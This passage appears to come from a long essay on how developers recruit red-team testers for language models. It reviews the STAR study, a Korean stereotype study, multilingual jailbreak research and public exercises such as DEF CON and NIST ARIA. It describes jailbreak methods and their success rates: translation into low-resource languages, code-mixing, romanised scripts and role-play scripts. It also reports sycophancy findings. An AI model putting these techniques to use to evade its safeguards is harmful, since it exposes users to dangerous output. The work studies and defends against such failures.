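These results don't rule out a real advantage or disadvantage for in-group attackers. Working back from the p-values gives rough 95% confidence intervals for the in-group advantage of −1 to +13 percentage points in breaking any rule and −9 to +3 points in breaking the assigned one. The p-values also imply that the comparison used a few hundred conversations per side. An experiment would need about 1,000 per side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 35% and 41%. It would need more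 if each person made many attacks, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. The attackers in STAR averaged 37 conversations each.

The design may also have hidden some of the advantage. Every attacker received instructions on which group to target and which rule to break, so an outsider did not have to think of the group in the first place. Someone working without instructions would have to know that a prejudice exists before testing for it. STAR also compares only how often the two groups succeeded, and equal success rates could conceal different discoveries. Suppose in-group and out-group attackers each find 40 distinct failures. If they find the same 40, recruiting both groups adds nothing, but if only 10 are the same, the two groups together find 70.

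Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, cites the study as linking gaps in testing to who does the red teaming, on the grounds that evaluators catch the failures their background prepares them to expect. The annotation result is consistent with that claim, but the attack result does not clearly support it. On this evidence, a developer who can recruit only a few members of a targeted group has a better reason to ask them to judge replies than to write attacks. Judging is also a substantial part of the work, taking 1,622 hours in STAR compared with 1,614 for attacking.

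Even in a project designed around matching, the researchers missed their recruitment targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. Six of the 313 participants (about 1.9%) described themselves as non-binary. All participants lived in the United States, all the attacks were in English, and the matching covered only race and gender. Four participants (about 1.3%) were Muslim, so a similar experiment on religious hatred would have needed new recruits.

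Shortages in combined categories matter because race and gender together made a significant difference to how often the chatbot produced hate speech or stereotypes, although neither did alone. It was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A roster can have the right number of women and the right number of Asian people but very few Asian men, and a recruiter who checks only the two totals will not notice.

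### Comparing topics with what users report

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their conversations with those in three other collections. One came from Anthropic's paid crowd workers in 2022, and another from a public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. The third contained conversations that ordinary users of a proprietary model had flagged because the model did something undesirable. Software placed conversations with similar wording near each other on a map and divided the map into 20 clusters, which reviewers labelled by topic.

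The table converts their counts into percentages of each collection. The labels are slightly shortened.

| Topic cluster | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, recommendations | 30.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Image analysis, software | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Refusals, AI training | 11.0 | 3.4 | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Politically sensitive | 5.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
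| Model unable to respond | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Facts, public-interest topics | 5.0 | 1.3 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| Creative writing, sexual content | 4.8 | 16.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Medicine, wellness | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 14.2 |
| Recommendations, fact-seeking | 3.4 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Passwords, security, stories | 2.6 | 0.2 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| Mathematics | 2.2 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Demographic hate | 2.2 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 9.7 |
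| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 25.5 |
| Crime, malicious use | 1.7 | 15.0 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Racism | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 16.2 |
| Drugs, explosives | 1.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Politics | 1.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Personal and financial data | 0.8 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 0.2 |
| Text editing, scripts, sexual content | 0.6 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4 | 21.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
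| **Overlap with flagged conversations** | | **30.4** | **44.9** | **30.8** |

The overlap in the last row is a simple measure of coverage. For each topic, take the smaller of the red team's share and the flagged share, then add up the results:

overlap = sum over topics of min(share of red-team conversations, share of flagged conversations)

Medicine makes up 3.9% of flagged conversations and 14.2% of STAR's, so it contributes 3.9 points to STAR's overlap. Advice makes up 30.1% of flagged conversations and 1.3% of STAR's, so it contributes only 1.3 points. Overlap ranges from zero, for two collections with no topics in common, to 100%, for two with identical proportions.

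Pooling the three red-team collections in equal parts gives an overlap of 46.0% with the flagged conversations, only about one point more than DEF CON alone, because all three collections lack the same kinds of conversation. Advice, software and images, and failures to respond make up 48.9% of the flagged conversations but 0.9% of the pool. The collections otherwise differ considerably, with overlaps of 34% to 41% between them.

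Weighting could not correct a gap this large. To give advice its proper share, an analyst would have to count each of DEF CON's 16 advice conversations about 73 times, so those 16 conversations would determine nearly a third of the result. STAR has no conversations in two clusters that account for 18.8% of what users flagged, so weighting could not make up for their absence. Some of that absence comes from the test's design rather than its participants. For example, participants could not upload documents.

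A low overlap is not necessarily a fault. STAR's designers aimed many of its conversations at hate speech and stereotypes, so racism and bias against women are its two most common topics. Users flag what bothers them, which may be a useless answer or an unnecessary refusal rather than a danger. Their flags also miss some harms, because someone who asks for help with a bomb and gets it has no reason to complain, and a person the model slanders in someone else's conversation cannot flag it.

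The map may also have separated conversations on similar subjects because the collections came from different models with different writing styles. The 31% overlap applies only to this division into 20 clusters, since merging clusters can raise the overlap but never lower it, and splitting them has the opposite effect.

The table also doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that open-ended instructions gave no broader coverage than their structured ones. When the measure of concentration used earlier for Anthropic's workers is applied to topics, DEF CON covered the equivalent of 10.3 equally common topics, Anthropic 8.3 and STAR 7.4. STAR was therefore the narrowest of the three, as one would expect from its targets. But the comparison does give developers a clear place to look, because users complained about ordinary advice more than anything else and all three red teams almost ignored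 it. Reading a few hundred of the flagged advice conversations would show whether they contain harm or only disappointment.

### Red teaming a stereotype about oneself

STAR's testers followed instructions that named the group to target. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* describes a South Korean study that recruited people who face a particular prejudice and let them decide how to provoke it. The participants were 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Koreans sometimes call such a university a *jibangdae*, a derogatory term that implies low academic standards, and many regard its graduates as inferior. The stereotype can affect hiring, friendship and marriage. Outsiders may accept it as a fair judgement of merit, so it is a good test of whether targets notice more.

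Advertisements on two online platforms, one for professionals and one for university students, attracted 117 volunteers. The researchers asked each person about their experience of the stereotype and used a questionnaire to screen for symptoms of trauma. They excluded seven people who reported signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness. Of the 20 people they chose, 14 were women and only two were over 30, so the group included almost no one who had lived with the stereotype through a long career.

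After a short lesson, each participant spent 45 minutes attacking a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT. They made 82 attacks and rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as unsuccessful. The researchers supplied templates for attacks, and many participants filled them with scenes from their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then phones a friend to talk about the tutor. Another participant kept the same structure but changed the speaker from a job interviewer to a senior manager, and then to a friend giving advice about a blind date.

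Several said they used their discomfort as a guide, pressing further whenever a reply felt like something they had heard before. This agrees with older research on ordinary users who look for bias in software. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that users' search strategies drew heavily on their own experience of prejudice.

The Korean participants did not always trust that discomfort when judging the replies. Some forced themselves to rate a reply as safe because it cited statistics, although it hurt to read. In-group judges can therefore understate harm as well as notice it. Many of the Korean participants also objected that the chatbot failed to challenge a biased remark, an objection that out-group annotators made more often in STAR. Belonging to a targeted group does not seem to give people a consistent standard of harm.

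The experiment had no out-group testers, so it cannot show whether the participants found more failures, or different ones, than other Koreans would have. A graduate of a prestigious Seoul university may have heard the same insults without being their target. The participants believed their experience gave them an advantage, and their prompts make this plausible. But they also knew which stereotype to look for, had templates to follow and scored their own attacks, so their 63% success rate cannot be compared with STAR's.

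### Protecting testers without leaving them out

The work increased participants' distress and negative feelings, each by about one standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma, and their regard for their group as a whole fell. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant said the chatbot's insults felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me", because it had learned from so many people.

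Many participants also felt proud of exposing the chatbot's prejudice, and most were willing to take part again. Fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short. Participants' individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Without a control group, the researchers could not tell how much of the distress came from being the target and how much from reading abuse for 45 minutes, and they did not follow up to see how long it lasted. They had also excluded volunteers with trauma symptoms, so the average effect on everyone who wanted to take part could have been worse.

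Red teaming can also distress people who are not its targets. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point out that testers often have to imagine themselves as a harasser or a trafficker, which can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values. They also warn that asking marginalised people to describe their own marginalisation can become exploitative. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) reports that Anthropic's testers felt positively about the work, while other testers interviewed by researchers and journalists did not.

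An organiser who takes these risks seriously may exclude the people most likely to suffer, who may also be the people the model harms most. The Korean researchers excluded 6% of their volunteers. By the bias formula, if those seven people would have judged 30 percentage points more replies to be harmful, leaving them out would lower the average by only 1.8 points. The effect on a search for harmful replies could be greater. Someone whom discrimination has left sleepless or constantly on guard may ask a chatbot for help that other people never need, and may be the only tester to discover that it responds by blaming them. The 6% may also understate how common such symptoms are in the group, since the advertisement's warning about offensive content probably discouraged some people from volunteering.

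Protective exclusion has gone wrong before in medicine. Gaikwad recalls that from 1977 to 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. The agency first defended the rule as a protection, but it meant that evidence about doses and side effects came mostly from men. The Korean screening was much narrower, because it excluded individuals with symptoms rather than a whole class of people. It also protected them from a known risk with little direct benefit to them. Still, both policies leave a gap in the evidence about people who will use the product.

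Organisers can reduce the risk without turning people away. The Korean researchers warned volunteers in advance, limited the attacks to one session, watched for signs of distress and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. STAR built in rest periods and let people opt out of tasks. Gillespie and colleagues object to organisers inferring that an exercise was safe because nobody used the therapists on call, since stigma or fear for their jobs may keep people away.

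Another option is to simulate the missing testers. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) gave automated attackers invented identities, such as a political strategist and a stay-at-home mother, which made their attacks more varied and more successful. The researchers caution that these personas are far from capturing real experience and can themselves be stereotypical. A model playing a regional graduate relies on what it has learned about regional graduates, so it may repeat the prejudice the test is meant to find.

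STAR's in-group attackers showed no clear advantage, which suggests that outsiders could make more of the attacks while members of the targeted group judge the replies. Judges would still have to read abuse, but they would not have to provoke it or pretend to agree with it. This would be a poor choice if in-group attackers find different failures, which STAR did not measure. People who should not do either job might still describe to a trained interviewer the situations in which they have experienced the prejudice, and other testers could then act out those situations with the model.

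## Languages the testers do not speak: the evidence from multilingual jailbreaks

In 2023, GPT-4 often answered harmful requests when they were translated from English into another language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 requests from an English test set into 12 languages. They translated GPT-4's replies back into English and labelled each one by hand as compliant, refusing or unclear. GPT-4 complied with 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. In each of the other eight languages, which have more training text, it complied with at most 14%.

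The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the four low-resource languages. It is close to the 84% that the search formula gives for four independent attempts, one at each language's own success rate. By the same measure, 22% of requests succeeded across four mid-resource languages and 11% across four high-resource ones. This measure fits an attacker who can try several languages. For someone who uses only Zulu, the relevant figure is the rate for Zulu alone, and the average rate for a single low-resource language was 35%. About two-thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. GPT-4 often identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it.

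In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 English requests into nine languages, creating a test set, MultiJail, that other researchers have since reused. They translated the models' replies into English with Google Translate and used GPT-4 to judge whether they were safe. GPT-4 rated 10.2% of its own replies in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese unsafe, compared with 3.6% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. For an older ChatGPT model, the rates were 14.9% and 4.3%.

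This roughly threefold gap appeared only when the researchers sent the requests without a jailbreak. When they added an English jailbreak, a role-play script popular online, GPT-4's rate of unsafe replies rose to 28% in English and an average of 41% in the other languages, but it differed little between high-resource and low-resource languages.

Few people would send the plain requests by accident, though Deng and colleagues present them as a test of what speakers might come across unintentionally. The researchers took 300 of the 315 requests from attacks that Anthropic's paid testers in the United States wrote in 2022, and the rest from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Anthropic's choice of testers therefore indirectly determined most of what the researchers asked in Bengali.

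### How large the gap is on newer models

Several leading commercial models now show little or no language gap on these tests, while some small open models still show a large one. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, reran MultiJail on 13 models. The models gave unsafe replies to 24.5% of requests in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Three models account for all of the gap: Mistral Large 3 (8.8 percentage points), EXAONE 3.5 7.8B (9.4) and Llama 3.1 8B (17.4). The average gap among the other ten is slightly below zero. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were each a fraction of a point safer in the low-resource languages. Lee and colleagues write that every OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model was within one point, but their list shows a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

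Both overall rates are far higher than GPT-4's in 2023, probably because of the mix of models or the way responses were judged, so the gaps are easier to compare than the rates. If low-resource languages supplied 15% of a model's harmful requests, then by the bias formula, leaving them out would have lowered GPT-4's measured unsafe rate in 2023 by about 1.0 percentage point. It would lower the rate by 2.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and raise it by 0.03 points for GPT-5.2.

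In some models, the safety gap between English and other languages has reversed. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail ten times on 61 configurations of 16 commercial models, collecting 1.9 million replies. English was the least safe language for 22 configurations. These included all 16 Grok configurations, so the finding mostly concerns one family of models. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A model can look safe because it has not understood the request, but the researchers found signs of this in only 2.2% of Grok's replies. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the 2023 studies would predict.

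Single translated requests also usually failed in a South African study of seven models from 2024 and early 2025. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time. They contrast this with a rate of 83% for Swahili in Deng and colleagues' work. But the rate for plain requests in that work was at most 17%, so the 83% probably comes from the tests with the added jailbreak. The real decline is therefore much smaller than the comparison implies.

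Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found a steep gradient. The table also includes a Korean comparison by Lee and colleagues, who sent short, plain requests to 14 models.

| Study | Languages | Models | Translator | Judge | Result for plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | English and nine others | 16 commercial | Native speakers (MultiJail) | GPT-5.2 | Unsafe rates of 2.3% to 28.1%; 22 of 61 configurations least safe in English |
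| Lee and colleagues | English, Korean | 14 commercial and open | Native speakers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | In Korean, closed models complied less (by 4.5 points) and global open models more (by 6.0 points) |
| Marx and Dunaiski | English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa, isiZulu | Seven commercial | Google Translate | People | Highest rate 17.4% (DeepSeek-V3 in isiZulu) |
| Ifebi and colleagues | 18, from English to Guarani | Three small open | Google Translate | WildGuard, a safety classifier | Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 8% in high-resource languages to over 70% in the lower-resource half |

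Ifebi and colleagues counted any reply that was not a refusal as a successful jailbreak, which inflates the success rate when a model is confused. Confusion can also make a model look safer. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's failure rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Aya 101's fell by 35 points. Aya 101 understood very little Yoruba, so its users would have got useless answers, which the test counted as safe.

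Models that act through software tools may follow a different pattern from chatbots. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) had AI attackers talk such models through harmful tasks in seven languages. The attacks did not consistently succeed more often in languages with fewer resources, although the study's least-resourced languages were Urdu and Telugu, which have far more digital text than Guarani.

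The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their developers have since replaced all three. Research on other languages is also scarce. *The state of multilingual LLM safety research*, a 2025 review by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, covered nearly 300 publications. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), it found a persistent and growing language gap in the research. Lemofouet and colleagues' review also reports that African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions. The measured gap between languages may have narrowed on leading models, but mostly in the few languages that researchers keep testing.

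### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not have detected the harm, or may have detected it and still failed to refuse. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that many failures are of the second kind. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba.

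To look for recognition, the researchers examined each model's hidden state, the long list of numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They averaged these numbers over harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction v. A prompt with hidden state h then has a harm score of

s = h · v

A higher score means the prompt looks more like the harmful examples. When the researchers removed this direction from the hidden states, the refusal rate for harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in one model and below 15% in the other two. Refusal therefore seems to depend on this direction.

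In low-resource languages, harmful prompts still tended to score higher than harmless ones. For most of the languages tested, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower than in high-resource languages. For example, a model might refuse any prompt that scores above 5. If harmful prompts score about 8 in English and 4 in Amharic, and harmless ones score about 0 in both, the scores still distinguish the two kinds in Amharic, but the model will answer both. When Aziz and colleagues raised the scores artificially, the models refused many requests they had previously answered, but still answered some.

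Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much weaker signs of recognition in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated how much of the English harm signal survives in another language:

retained share = (r_English · r_language) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100%

Each r is the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. The share was below 10% for nearly every pair of language and model. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. A small positive share fits Aziz and colleagues' account, because a weak signal can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A negative share does not fit, because it means harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues found negative shares for Hausa and Amharic in Llama, and for Hausa and Swahili in Mistral.

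Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to find their direction. For each model, they used the stage of processing where that direction had the most effect on refusal. Oppong and colleagues used only English, reported their main figures for one fixed stage, and did not check whether the models refused. Ifebi and colleagues' results suggest that both kinds of failure occur. In languages such as Hindi and Turkish, they could detect harm in the hidden states even when the model did not refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, detection fell towards chance in the later stages. All this evidence comes from small open models, because outsiders cannot inspect the hidden states of GPT-5.2 or Claude.

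If a model recognises that a request is harmful, a developer may need only modest help from people who speak the language. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to widen the gap between the models' refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests to 54.5 percentage points. Two earlier methods reached 33.6 and 6.8 points with the same examples. Ordinary safety training may need more help from speakers, since *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports little or no improvement from training on data in low-resource languages.

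### What translation software can replace

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) points out that recruiting native speakers for red-teaming is slow and expensive, so developers have reason to ask whether English speakers with translation software could do the work instead. The answer depends on which of three claims the developer wants to test: that attackers can exploit languages they do not speak, that native speakers encounter harmful output without looking for it, or that only someone who knows a language can judge the replies.

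English speakers with translation software are a good stand-in for attackers who would work the same way. Both have the same tools and the same limits, including any replies the software garbles. The method is also cheap. Google charged $0.02 per 1,000 characters when Yong and colleagues used its translation service.

Attackers now have less to gain from machine translation. Marx and Dunaiski machine-translated 55 multi-turn attacks that had each worked on some model in English, and ran them on seven models. On average, the attacks worked best in English. Human testers, most of them native speakers of the African languages in the study, then corrected the opening message and continued the conversation in their own way.

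| Language | Automated | Human testers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. But English needed no translation, and its success rate rose by more with human testers than the rates for three of the four African languages. Much of the increase may come from people adapting to a model's replies, which a fixed script cannot do. The automated averages also appear to cover all seven models, whereas people tested only three and skipped Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant. Testers judged their own conversations as well.

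The researchers kept only the conversations that machine translation handled best, about a tenth of the original set. Native speakers might have made more difference to the conversations they left out.

Translation software is much less useful for finding harm that native speakers encounter without looking for it, because an English speaker using the software still doesn't know what native speakers ask. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a model that, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A tester in San Francisco could easily translate a question about such a product, but would first have to know that the product existed.

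Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, came closer than the jailbreak studies to measuring this kind of harm. They presented six open models with opinions on 33 topics in 38 languages and compared the probabilities each model assigned to two replies, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or declining. All six favored the agreeing reply more often in languages almost absent from their tuning data, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages. The increase ranged from 11 to 36 points and was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones.

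This result shows that a team can use machine translation to test for some unsought harm, provided that somebody checks the translations. Shah and colleagues recruited two bilingual volunteers for each language to check theirs. Because the models chose between ready-made replies, the result does not show what they would have written themselves. It also does not show how often Khmer speakers express such opinions to a chatbot.

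Judging replies through translation works best for obvious failures. Instructions for committing a crime usually remain recognisable in a rough translation, but an insult or a dangerous implication may not. Deng and colleagues report agreement of 0.86 between GPT-4 and human judges, where 1 is perfect, but both read the same English translations, so the figure does not measure what the translations lost. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers judge replies in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, used Google Translate for other languages, and found agreement of about 0.8 with GPT-5.2.

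AI judges can also be less accurate outside English, even in a language with plenty of training data. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5's agreement with human experts fell from 0.80 for English prompts to 0.65 for the same prompts in Korean. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) finds that safety filters score highest in English, so their English scores overstate how well they perform in African languages.

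A model can look safer in a language than it is if the judge is worse at recognising unsafe replies in that language. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are unsafe in both English and Hausa, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones in each. If the judge recognises 90% of the unsafe replies in English but only 60% in Hausa, the measured unsafe rates will be 10.8% for English and 7.8% for Hausa. A developer using these figures would prioritise English, although the model is equally unsafe in both languages. Asking Hausa speakers to judge even a small random sample of the replies would expose the error.

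### Dialects, mixed languages and informal spelling

A sampling frame built from a list of languages can still have gaps. Yong and colleagues tested Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, but many people who chat online in Arabic use Egyptian, Moroccan or another regional variety. Nigerian Pidgin, a widely spoken English-based language, is easy to leave off a list that already includes English and Yoruba. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found that one model, Qwen3 32B, was 15 points more vulnerable in Pidgin than in English, but 12 points less vulnerable in Yoruba, apparently because it understood Yoruba less well.

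Lemofouet and colleagues note that mixing languages is an ordinary way of speaking in much of Africa. Safety researchers tend to treat it as a form of attack. In *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues translated only the harmful words of each request and left the rest in English. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 82% of these requests when the harmful words were in Yoruba and 85% when they were in Zulu.

Changing the script had an even larger effect in some languages. Llama failed to refuse 15% of harmful requests in ordinary Hindi, but 99% when software converted it into Latin letters. For Korean, another model's rate rose from 14% to 98%. But in Scottish Gaelic and French, the rate fell to zero.

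These figures come from software-generated text, and some replies counted as successes may have been harmless misunderstandings. Someone typing Hindi on a phone in Latin letters uses informal spellings that a conversion program would not produce. Even so, the results give recruiters a reason to ask people how they write as well as which languages they speak. A roster could include ten Hindi speakers who all tested the model in the standard Devanagari script, and its list of languages would not show that Hindi in Latin letters went untested.

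### From attack rates to recruitment

A high attack rate in Zulu does not by itself show that a developer needs Zulu-speaking attackers, because Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to find GPT-4's weakness in Zulu, and a developer could look for similar weaknesses the same way. A low rate doesn't show that speakers are unnecessary either. GPT-5.2's negligible gap on MultiJail, for example, was measured on 315 requests, nearly all written by testers in the United States.

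Native speakers checked 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of those requests for Zhang and colleagues and found noticeable translation problems in 106. In one, a phrase for starting a car without its key had become a phrase for warming it up. The checkers also examined 30 well-translated requests that had produced unusually large differences from English. They found cultural mismatches in 12 of these, such as references to the FBI or to specifically American racial slurs. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much harder requests were for models to handle safely in another language. The translation errors therefore do not invalidate the overall rates, but the test set still mainly covers things that worried Americans.

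Rewriting requests for a local setting does not reliably expose more failures. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite prompts using local idioms and circumstances, but the models' internal harm signals hardly differed from those for literal translations, with a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. Lee and colleagues had Korean translators replace American places and institutions with Korean ones, which lowered the average harm score by 4 points on a 100-point scale. The direction of the effect varied by request. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States, but planned one from China to Korea.

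Models did fail more often on culturally adapted material in two other Korean test sets. Lee and colleagues attribute part of the difference in one set to its new questions about sensitive subjects in Korean history and society. Their own method kept the original attack and changed the names. If they are right, local testers will contribute most when they can choose the subject. This probably also applies to misinformation, since *Anecdoctoring* (2025) observes that claims vary by culture as well as language.

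Testing with translated attacks can also underestimate what a local attacker could achieve. The experts who wrote the original attacks for *ROK-FORTRESS* repeatedly adjusted them in English against mostly American models. In Korean, the same attacks scored 10 points lower for harm on average. When the researchers reduced the attacks to plain requests, the average difference in compliance between the languages was only 0.9 points, and most of the open models complied more in Korean than in English. Some of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from attacks that became less effective when translated. A Korean attacker would adjust the wording in Korean until it worked, and English speakers with translation software would struggle to do the same.

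Speakers of the same language can also get very different results. Marx and Dunaiski's three isiZulu testers had success rates ranging from 29% to 79%, so a developer who hired only one of them could have concluded that the model was either fairly safe or very unsafe in isiZulu.

To test directly whether to recruit native speakers, researchers would give them and English speakers with translation software the same number of hours and the same open-ended instructions. Other native speakers would judge the model's replies without knowing which group had prompted them, and the researchers would count the distinct failures that only one group found. Marx and Dunaiski ran a similar experiment, but gave every tester a goal and an opening message. Their experiment could show whether native speakers were better at reaching an American tester's goal, but not whether they would have chosen a different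 goal.

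## Opening recruitment to the public

Some organisers let testers volunteer. The first large exercise of this kind was in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, where leading AI companies let visitors attack their language models. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, names AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence among the organisers. About 2,200 people took part in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players score points by completing set challenges. Anyone at the conference could join, so the sampling frame was people who go to hacking conferences.

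In 2024 Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises tests of AI systems, helped run two exercises with a wider reach, one across the United States and one in nine Asia-Pacific countries.

### An open call across the United States

The American exercise was part of a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol in the online round, and 457 people did. The organisers describe their recruitment in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. They invited AI researchers, security professionals, data scientists, software engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers, so the publicity targeted a narrower group than was eligible. The news site Axios reported the call on 23 August 2024 in *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI*, and sign-up closed 17 days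 later.

Volunteers tried to make a television guide reveal how a series ends, a meal planner suggest food the user could not eat, and a travel planner state falsehoods. NIST meant these harmless tasks to stand in for serious ones, with the plot of a television series, for example, representing private or dangerous information. An application also failed if it withheld something it should have provided.

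*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. After calibrating their judgements, annotators recorded 49 violations and 218 cases without one. These counts combine the volunteers' attacks with scripted tests and ordinary use, so they do not show how often the volunteers' attacks succeeded.

For three of the applications, NIST (2025) gives example scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The volunteers' conversations scored 3.5 to 3.8, based on annotators' ratings. Conversations in which other people used the same applications for ordinary purposes scored 3.1 to 3.6. In these examples, people trying to break the applications were only slightly better at exposing problems than people trying to plan a trip or a meal.

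Open eligibility removes one barrier, the need for a contact at the company. A volunteer still had to hear about the exercise in time, have a good internet connection and some free time, read instructions in English, and find AI interesting enough to take part. Small disadvantages multiply across these five barriers. If members of some group are 80% as likely as other people to get past each one, they are only 0.8⁵, or 33%, as likely to enrol.

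### From 457 volunteers to one team

The online round also served as a qualifier for an exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, on 24–26 October. The organisers picked the team from the 30 highest scorers, about one volunteer in 15. The online round ran until 9 October, according to *Red Teaming*, a participant's web page. Anyone chosen on final scores therefore had about two weeks to arrange a three-day stay in Virginia.

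NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* measures performance by the number and types of vulnerabilities found, the success rate of attacks and the number of turns each successful attack took. NIST encouraged volunteers to attempt the tasks several times, which probably favoured people with more free time.

Choosing participants by score rather than reputation lets a self-taught tester with no degree or contacts earn a place by finding failures. It also helps the organisers spend their limited budget for an in-person event on people who have shown they can do the work. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes the resulting team as coming from a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines.

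But someone who finds many failures may add little to a team if others find the same ones. Suppose Ana finds ten failures, Ben finds nine of the same ten, and Chloe finds three that nobody else noticed. Ana and Ben have the highest totals, but together they cover ten failures, while Ana and Chloe cover 13. An organiser could account for this overlap by choosing the top scorer first, then repeatedly adding the person who found the most failures that the team had missed.

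Small groups can also be left out by chance. If ten of the 457 volunteers spoke Gujarati and scored as well as everyone else, there would be about an even chance that none of them reached the top 30. If the scoring favoured techniques that work in English, the Gujarati speakers would be less likely to reach it. Skill at extracting television plots may not carry over to the Arlington targets, which included a video generator and other office software.

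Participants in the Arlington exercise still found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. For example, when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups. The Decoder puts attendance at about 40, so some participants may not have come from the top 30.

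### Why many volunteers are not a representative sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error in an average taken from people who select themselves:

average among participants − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

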